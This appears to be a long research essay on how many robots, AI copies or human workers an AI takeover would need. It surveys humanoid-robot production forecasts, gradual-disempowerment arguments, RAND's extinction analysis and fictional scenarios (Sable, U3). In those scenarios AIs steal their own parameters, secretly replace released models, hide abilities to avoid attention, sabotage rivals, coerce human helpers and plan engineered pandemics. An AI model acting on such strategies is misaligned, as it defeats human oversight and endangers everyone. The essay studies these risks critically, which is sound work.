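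Counts of humanoid robots vary a lot. Counterpoint counted 22,000 for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher figure from a different Chinese industry body. These counts may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts only robots taller than 140 cm that do commercial or professional work other than research and entertainment. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) gives the IFR's count of about 7,000 sold in 2025, and people often had to operate these robots remotely.

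The growth in humanoid shipments fits the rapid rise that Lee said would change his mind, but the robots' uses don't. More than 60 percent of the shipments Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, so about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. These shipments show that factories can make humanoids in quantity, but robots that greet visitors can't keep a power station running.

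Factories depend much more on older kinds of robot. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. The federation expects 806,000 in 2029, which is only steady growth. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), manufacturers have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. Even in South Korea, the most automated country, the figure is 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers. One robot can do the work of several people, so these ratios don't measure the share of work that machines do, but they do show that factories still employ many people.

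### How fast output could grow

Ordinary forecasts for humanoid robots are modest. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 by 2030. Omdia analysts cited by Fortune (2026) think shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

Denain and Rivière estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and funding were unlimited. They looked first at wartime production, such as American fighter planes, whose output grew about 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, and synthetic rubber, which took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. In the cases they thought most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If a similar shock hit robotics at the end of 2027, the world could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by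 the end of 2030.

They then checked whether factories and parts could support this. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

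The tightest bottleneck is the reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint that trades speed for strength. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if none were used for anything else. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers.

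Suppliers can expand, however, since a reducer is much easier to make than a chip. With that expansion, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. AI 2027 describes a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier than that. If most of those are humanoids, this is well beyond what Denain and Rivière think possible. But they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots, so their numbers are a poor guide to what would happen if superintelligent AI ran the factories.

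These estimates are more useful for testing Cotra's date. At 7.5 million robots a year, the middle of the plausible range, it would take about 13 years to make Lee's lower figure of 100 million. If output doubled every year from that level, it would take about four. The AIs would then have 100 million robots about seven years after robots became really useful, including the three years needed to reach 7.5 million a year. For Cotra's ten-year forecast to hold, robots would have to become really useful by about the start of 2029. Nobody has worked out how many robots the AIs would need, but if a few million were enough, that deadline could be several years later.

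### Killing everyone, or ruling them

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that, in a world without superintelligence or microscopic self-replicating machines, preparing for human extinction would take more than weapons. An AI needs a constant supply of electricity and people don't, so a war that wrecked the grid could destroy the AI while some people survived. If the AI built ordinary robots openly, other countries would notice and attack before it was ready.

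The essay therefore has an AI take over a single country first, by advising its leader, getting a puppet elected or staging a coup. The AI rules through people so that outsiders don't realise it is in control. It then builds a robot economy, partly underground, in which robots make more robots. Finally, it attacks with several engineered diseases at once, nuclear strikes and swarms of drones.

According to the essay, the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Its guess is that this might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part to build. A year is hard to reconcile with an economy that large, since Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months for a single robot factory in China, even with unlimited money. Twenty giant factories would also be hard to hide. A self-sufficient population might need much less than a world-sized economy, but it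 would then have few spare parts and little protection against retaliation.

Drones are already plentiful, and Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 300 to 500 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Drones can kill people but can't replace the workers who run a power station, so AIs could well have the means to attack humanity years before they could manage without it.

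AIs might have no reason to manage without human labor. The same essay concedes that an AI could rule the world without any robots by enslaving people, and that only an AI that wants a world without humans needs machines to replace them. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra described AIs directing unskilled workers through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubted that people would put up with it. The tens of millions of workers he thought necessary would have to be at mines, forests and telephone lines all over the world. AIs that controlled only one country couldn't rely on workers elsewhere, so AIs with few robots would need political control over much of the world's supply chain.

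Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and she would like somebody to measure the number and track it as it falls. A million essential workers would be hard to coerce, but if the number fell to a few thousand, she says, AIs could get by with a small group of people whom they had threatened or who had chosen to join them.

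## Gradual disempowerment: loss of control without an attack

People have less leverage over AIs that want to rule them if those AIs need fewer workers. Governments and companies run by people also need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why they treat people reasonably well. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and people could lose their say in how society runs without any AI rebelling or wanting to. This scenario resembles part I of Christiano's, but it puts less weight on AIs pursuing goals that are easy to measure and more on how much governments and companies depend on people.

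### What people have to offer

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is being needed, since no economy, state or culture has ever been able to run without people. They think the second may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Even governments that murdered their own citizens needed human soldiers and officials, which limited what they could do and for how long.

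People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so most companies have to make things people will buy. If AI replaces human workers, people lose their wages, and unless they get money some other way, companies will increasingly sell to other customers. These might be firms run largely by AIs, which buy chips and electricity. Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, because a company that has a person check every decision will be slower than its rivals. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, and few of these obligations apply to AI. As people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, employers have another reason to automate those jobs.

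States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. The police and the army can also refuse an order, and the population can revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks, since a government could spot a protest before it grew and wouldn't need loyal soldiers to use force. If AIs draft and interpret laws, people could also become unable to use the legal system without AI help.

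Cultural ideas and customs have always spread from person to person, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. Harmful ideologies can last a long time, but they need living believers. If AIs write, recommend and eventually consume most cultural material, ideas will no longer need human believers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it lasted partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

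### Why the three might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which people usually expect governments to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments, can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence lawmakers and popular attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers would likewise have the money and motive to lobby against limits on AI and persuade the public that such limits are backward.

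Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who can't find work, those people come to depend on the government. If it regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people see and hear. Giving voters more direct power would help limit the government's power, but would leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on public opinion.

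Two follow-up papers describe how the decline might spread. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because people govern both the economy and the state using the values they get from it. Its main evidence is social media. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, though researchers still dispute the size of those effects. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a government around 2049 that keeps rushing to rescue visibly collapsing sectors and never deals with the slower loss of people's economic role. In this scenario, elections still take place, but representatives mostly approve what algorithms recommend.

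### A state that stops living off wages

A government could come to depend less on its people even as everyone gets richer. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 million adults and taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. Over some decades, AI triples national income while the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent.

| Billions a year (invented figures) | Before | After |
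|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Capital income | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax on capital | 60 | 405 |
| Total tax | 240 | 495 |
| Part of the tax that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

Before the change, if all workers refused to pay tax, the government would have to raise the tax on capital income from 15 to 60 percent to make up the loss. After the change, it would only have to raise it to 18.3 percent. If ten companies of equal size then earned all the capital income, any three of them would pay more tax than the entire workforce, so ministers would have good reason to listen to them before workers.

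The government could pay every adult 25,500 a year, or 255 billion in total, and still have its original 240 billion for everything else. With their wages after tax, people would have 465 billion to spend, up from 420 billion. They would be richer on average and no AI would have disobeyed an order, but 55 percent of their money would come from the state, which could cut the payment and would lose little if people complained.

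There would also be constant pressure to limit the payment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which models an economy where nearly all income eventually goes to capital, predicts that capital owners would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. In the example, if the economy grew 10 percent a year and the payment 5 percent, the payment would be 63 percent larger after ten years, but its share of national income would have fallen from 8.5 to 5.3 percent. People might not notice their shrinking share, since their payments would have gone up every year.

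*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that taxing profits more heavily wouldn't slow the change either. A firm that makes a profit π and pays a proportional tax t keeps (1 − t)π. The same amount of automation maximizes both π and (1 − t)π, so the firm automates as much as before. A tax on each automated task would change the firm's choice, because it would make automating that task less profitable.

The nearest real cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from resources such as oil and have less need to tax their citizens or answer to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, uses the comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries and better evidence for the milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but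 have little say. These cases don't show that oil money always has this effect, since Norway has a great deal of it and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

### Degrees and indicators instead of a number

Kulveit and colleagues give no number of AI copies or share of work at which people would lose control. They call the mild outcome, in which people stay well off, relative disempowerment and the severe one absolute disempowerment, and they apply both terms to the economy, culture and the state. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In the relative case for the state, elections continue while AIs write and carry out the laws. In the absolute case, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage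 and governs them by rules they can't understand.

They also propose indicators that governments or researchers could track:

- the labour share, and AI's share of GDP as a separate category from labour and capital;
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs mostly make, and how much AIs spend without supervision;
- how much of the most widely consumed content people created;
- how complex legislation has become, and what part AI plays in courts, policy and the security forces.

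They don't set a danger level for any of these. They list where the "key thresholds or tipping points" lie as an open research question. They write that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" because people would lose the means of correcting it, but they don't say when. They think people can still intervene today, but they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

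The only probabilities in the paper are from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He estimated a 50 percent chance, in addition to other AI risks, that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His scenario requires automated industries that can together sustain an economy without humans, which is nearly the same condition as Cotra's self-sufficiency.

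### Why a share of work is hard to use

A rule such as "people lose control once AI does 80 percent of the work" would hold only if the same share had the same effect everywhere. In the invented country, much would depend on who owned the ten companies. If every adult owned an equal part, people could get by without wages or a government payment. They would be far weaker, at the same labour share of 10 percent, if a few families owned everything.

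Measures of AI use have a related problem. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many would say it gives them more power. The essay suggests adding interviews and other social research to the adoption figures to find out what people give up when they use AI.

The one chart of wages in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows pay rising for a while as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapsing before machines can do everything, so wages would look healthy until quite late. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces this chart to a model by the economists Korinek and Suh and notes that it shows only one of their scenarios. That scenario assumes a limit to how complex useful work can get. Another assumes no limit, so people can keep moving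 to harder tasks and hold on to their share of income, at least at first. Nobody knows which assumption is right.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. A low score describes one moment, and the paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of recovering. Even a reliable measure of influence would not show whether people could regain it, and the share of work done by AI is very weak evidence of that.

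### Attempts to measure it

The closest thing to a mathematical threshold comes from RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In this model, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everybody else wants. The model tracks how many decisive coalitions there are, how small they can be and whether people or AIs are in them.

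In a five-member committee that votes by majority, for example, any three members can win a vote. If AIs replace two members, nine of the ten possible three-member majorities include an AI, but all ten still include at least one person. If an AI replaces a third member, the AIs can outvote the people on everything. The threshold for this committee is three seats, but a society makes its decisions in millions of places with different rules, and nobody has a list of them.

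Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose influence. Organisations can remove people from decisions, give AIs a vote, or let AIs choose which options reach the people who decide. The last is the hardest to detect by counting the human members of a committee, since all five could be human and still see only the proposals an AI had picked. The process ends when a single smallest coalition can decide everything. Under their definition, that coalition could be one human dictator, so the model also covers the concentration of power among people.

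They recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisions about matters such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure, and that organisations test whether they could go back to making decisions themselves. They suggest tailoring the minimum to each field but don't propose a figure.

There are some data on disempowerment at the smaller scale of single conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that sorts transcripts without showing researchers what any user wrote. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could lead somebody to believe false things, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer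 than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In some cases the AI wrote whole romantic messages, including the emojis and the time to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

Among conversations that users rated, the proportion with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase may reflect a change in who was leaving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a concern for companies that train models on users' approval.

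Sharma and colleagues connect individual cases, such as an unhappy love letter, to the much larger problem of losing control over an economy. They suggest that people will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against AIs alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have stopped thinking for themselves, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still officially doing it. The data don't measure how often this happens at work.

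Research on the subject is still at an early stage. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (May 2025), Raymond Douglas listed studies others could take up, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

### The labour share in 2026

The labour share is the one indicator on the list with a long official record, at least in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 53.0 percent of what businesses outside farming produced between July and September 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau first put the previous quarter at 52.8 percent, so it must since have revised that figure upwards. Revisions of this size are normal, and a quarterly change of a few tenths of a point means little.

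The Commerce Department uses a different measure, the share of the country's gross income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that the share going to corporate profits reached a record.

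The US labour share began to fall long before modern AI, though these numbers look like the start of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, as saying that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, so it has lost about 11 points in 26 years. At that pace it would reach zero in roughly another 130 years. The official series also fits badly with the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. That claim comes from a different dataset, and the choice of dataset matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the share as a warning sign.

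Figures on AI's role in work mostly count users. Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a digest of speeches by central bankers, reports that the proportion of large firms using AI rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, and that the proportion of workers using it rose from 30 to 45 percent in about six months. A firm counts as a user whether AI answers a few emails or runs the accounts department, so neither figure measures how much of the work AI does.

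If AI had already taken over much of people's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the same as its average since 1947. The evidence from hiring is mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. The fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they think rising interest rates explain the timing better. Job creation was near zero in 2025, but Barr (2026) observed in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that growth in the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) was also near zero. AI may have contributed to the record low, but these figures can't show how much.

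### Would the owners and voters still be in charge?

Davidson, who estimated how many copies GPT-4's hardware could run, thinks the argument supports a prediction of extreme inequality among people rather than a loss of human control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will own the machines. If AIs aren't paid, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, the ease of copying them would push their wages down, and governments could tax what was left. He expects a small number of people to hold most of the power and sees little reason why they would lose it.

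In the discussion that followed, defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that people can own something on paper and have no control over it. Britain collects taxes in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends them. Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed. The defenders also argued that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why that would be more true in the future than it is today. The reply was that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That is a good answer to anyone who expects to live on shares, but it doesn't explain how the people who run the state would lose their own power.

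Voters are in a weaker position than owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, notes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud questioned how long that power would protect them. He described liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. If he is right, a government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore an election with much milder consequences than governments face now. Norway's example suggests that established institutions can outlast a state's need for taxes, but Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything else.

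Davidson's argument also depends on AIs that do what people want. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than they are, to warn them if they were about to lose control. There would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

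The defenders respond by asking whom the AIs would obey. A ministry's AI would presumably serve the ministry, and the minister might end up approving whatever it proposed. If the AI instead served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Duvenaud adds that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AIs capable of organising effective protest. Davidson asked why a minister wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AI's instructions, and the paper doesn't describe any case in enough detail to settle the question.

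He does sketch a version that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 companies build leading models and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Users come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and it becomes fashionable to let AIs pursue their own projects. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and slowly lose influence. Sharma and colleagues' study gives this a little support, since users gave favorable ratings to the conversations that were worst for them.

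*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common to gradual scenarios, that AI will keep improving while people lose their place in society. Building AI takes enormous investment, international trade and governments that keep order. A society with mass unemployment and a collapsing tax base might not be able to sustain these. That could stop the process partway, though the result might be a long depression rather than a recovery of human influence.

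The history of the labour share is another reason for doubt. In the United States it has fallen from about 64 to 53 percent since 2000, and workers still elect and remove governments. This counts against assuming that each lost point reduces workers' political power. But this period is a poor test of what would happen if the share fell near zero, because a general strike would stop the country now as surely as it would have in 2000.

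Davidson also argues that people can wait to act, because a slow process would give them time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Competition between countries makes this less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if some countries hold AI back to protect their citizens' influence and others don't, the most powerful economies could become those where people have the least say. They therefore see most limits on AI's influence as temporary measures that would depend on international agreement.

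## Arguments that a small number of AIs would be enough

Most of the scenarios so far depend on people using AI on a large scale, across the economy or at least throughout one company's research. An older view holds that this is unnecessary, because an AI much cleverer than people could start with very few resources and acquire more itself. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes a version of this view that was common a decade or two ago, the "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team builds a system that improves its own design and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little hardware. The essay is sympathetic to the scenario, but claims that the vast majority of AI safety researchers rate it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

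### Sable's 2,000 chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, presented the older view to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The middle of the book is a story about Sable, a model built by the fictional company Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to the book outlines the plot.

In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic tests its AI, Sable, overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) for 16 hours. Like OpenBrain's later models in *AI 2027*, Sable thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a video retelling* quotes the book's calculation that Sable, at a hundred vectors a second on each GPU, gets through more than a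 trillion vectors that night. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to match it.

It is hard to say how many copies of Sable there are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other, and assume it thinks better when it runs on more machines. The video's makers used many separate copies instead, because that is closer to how current models work. They think the story still works without a major breakthrough in design.

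After Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, the model steals its own parameters and gets hold of 2,000 GPUs. The test used a hundred times as many, so at the same speed Sable would need about two months to do as much thinking as it did that night. Its parameters take up eight terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2,000 of them could hold at most about 20 copies of the model.

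Sable's population is much larger than this suggests, because those chips run only the instance in charge. It directs all the other instances, which Galvanic's customers run on their own networks. Galvanic then releases a smaller model to the public, Sable-mini, which Sable has secretly replaced with its own design. The story has no total for these copies, but there are enough for Sable to give attention to every person on Earth. Sable builds up its resources for about five months before it moves against humanity, and by then people have deployed it very widely.

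The story also gives no number for Sable's human helpers. They include lonely people it befriends, people who front for its social media accounts, lobbyists, criminals, researchers who take bribes, and someone who houses its robots in a barn.

Sable has a lasting memory and could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem unsolved when the book came out, but doesn't, to avoid attention. But it can't redesign itself without risking its goals, and it becomes superintelligent only three years after leaving Galvanic. Until then, it needs a shrinking human population to help run the infrastructure, with robots replacing the workers who die.

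Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, who can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They find it entirely plausible that Sable would have gone straight to superintelligence if Galvanic had simply told it to improve itself as much as possible. So they don't regard 2,000 GPUs or a worldwide customer base as necessary.

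According to Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, although companies train leading models on tens of thousands. This is a rule about who may develop AI, so it doesn't mean that an AI on nine GPUs could take over. But such a low limit makes sense only if better software could make a small amount of hardware very dangerous.

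### U3's 10,000 chips

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tells a similar story about U3, a model at the fictional company OpenEye. Clymer calls it a "worst nightmare", not a prediction, and doesn't expect progress to be this fast.

U3 starts out about as good as a top researcher and ten times as fast, and OpenEye has the equivalent of 1,000 copies of its best researcher. Within weeks U3 works at 20 times human speed, then at 100 times. Software improvements run out at around 1,000 times the speed of a human expert.

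In Clymer's scenario, a stolen copy of U3 gets onto the internet, earns money and assembles the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in hidden clusters around the world. U3 keeps these clusters small and uses them for work that needs quick contact with the outside world, such as trading or talking to people. It does most of its thinking in OpenEye's data centres, which it secretly controls. Other stolen copies are running in Israel, China and Russia. Clymer gives no total number of copies.

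Clymer's story is a better example than Sable of an AI that wins without wide deployment. OpenEye sells the public a weaker model and keeps U3 in a secret division with fewer than 20 staff. U3 decides it can't wait for generals and chief executives to put it in charge.

In Clymer's story, the AI's human helpers are laboratory staff who think they work for an ordinary startup and take instructions through earbuds. Later it recruits from criminal groups and cults, whose members work at its hidden bases in return for protection. Clymer doesn't say how many people help it. In the story's August 2026, people outnumber robots by a million to one, so there are about 8,000 robots. If those are humanoids, the real world already has several times as many, but the story's robots are much more useful because their software is far better.

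In the story, only 3 percent of people are alive by January 2027, and a reader objected that so few couldn't keep industry running. Three percent is about 240 million people, well above the tens of millions who Cotra guesses sustain today's AIs. But the survivors are scattered and starving, and few of them would know how to run a chip factory. U3 is building nuclear power plants by 2029 and has more robots than human workers by 2031.

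Clymer says his guesses about the ending are "probably wildly off". To readers who think that the experiments would take too long, or that governments would stop U3, he replies that a blogger can't think of everything a nation of superhuman AIs could. That is a reasonable warning against relying on one's own imagination, but the same reply could be made to any objection, so it isn't evidence that U3 would win.

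### Bottlenecks and rivals

In both stories, the AI quickly gains a large advantage in ability and turns it into physical power before anyone else catches up. If that can happen, a small number of AIs would be enough.

Collier doubts that AI abilities would jump suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the jump two sentences in their introduction, but Collier argues that their certainty of disaster depends on it. AI has improved quickly, but along fairly predictable lines. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, Collier describes Sable as an AI that wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. If abilities grew more gradually, people would probably see weaker models try to escape and fail first, and would have more than one chance to learn how to control them. Yudkowsky has answered that his arguments don't need a fast jump.

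The jump would also have to speed up work in the physical world. U3's biggest bottleneck is that many experiments take days however fast it thinks. In Clymer's scenario, U3 runs many tests at once and replaces others with simulations. The simulations become so good that work takes about four months when human scientists expected it to take at least a decade. If simulations can't replace that much laboratory work, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people could still spend years waiting for results, and somebody might notice it.

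Rivals are a problem for both AIs. OpenEye's closest competitors are four months behind it, and one of their models accuses U3 of being misaligned. U3 replaces some rival AIs with imitations that share its goals, but leaves the best-defended ones alone. Sable sabotages other companies but cannot reach some military laboratories. In both stories the AI attacks partly because it fears that others will catch up. In Clymer's story, there is also a limit to how much software can improve. Once several countries get near that limit, the number of chips each one has determines how many AIs it can run. Ability would then no longer decide the outcome, and estimates based on the number of AIs, like Karnofsky's, would matter again.

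Lifland thinks escaping with little hardware is a poor strategy for most AIs. Neither story relies much on it, since Sable and U3 do most of their work on computers that other people pay for.

Real systems don't yet seem to have the advantage these scenarios require. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

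### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

| Commander | Own soldiers | Opponents | Local allies | Plague or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | about 500 on landing, 1,000 in the final assault | an empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | smallpox |
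| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | a much bigger empire | some Inca generals, and emperors he controlled | both |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | richer states, some with more cannon | local rulers in several conflicts | neither |

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Europeans had been practising this kind of conquest for decades. By analogy, an AI might need only somewhat better software and somewhat better judgement than its opponents. It might succeed even if it started out knowing little about the world and had to compete with other AIs, as the conquistadors competed with one another. He warns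 that he is no historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, and smallpox had killed many of their soldiers and commanders by the time he came back. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no plague to help him but wanted only to hold a string of ports, not to rule the countries behind them. Even if conquest needs disorder, this might not protect people from AI, since both Sable and U3 cause the disorder themselves.

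Local politics is a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, the Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the attacking army, which was roughly as large as the defending one. So a small group took charge of a large coalition rather than defeating a large group by itself. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was a large part of the Spaniards' success. He suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers beat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. A few AIs might then be enough, but they would need a large number of people on their side.

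The conquistadors could also live on captured food, while an AI needs electricity and replacement chips. Some conquests were slow. The Spanish, for example, took about 40 years to secure Peru.

### RAND's test of extinction

The most detailed scepticism comes from RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on it, describes the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

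They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. Disease was a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Deliberate and extreme warming of the climate could in theory make the Earth uninhabitable. None of this could happen by accident, and an AI would need four things:

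- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people.

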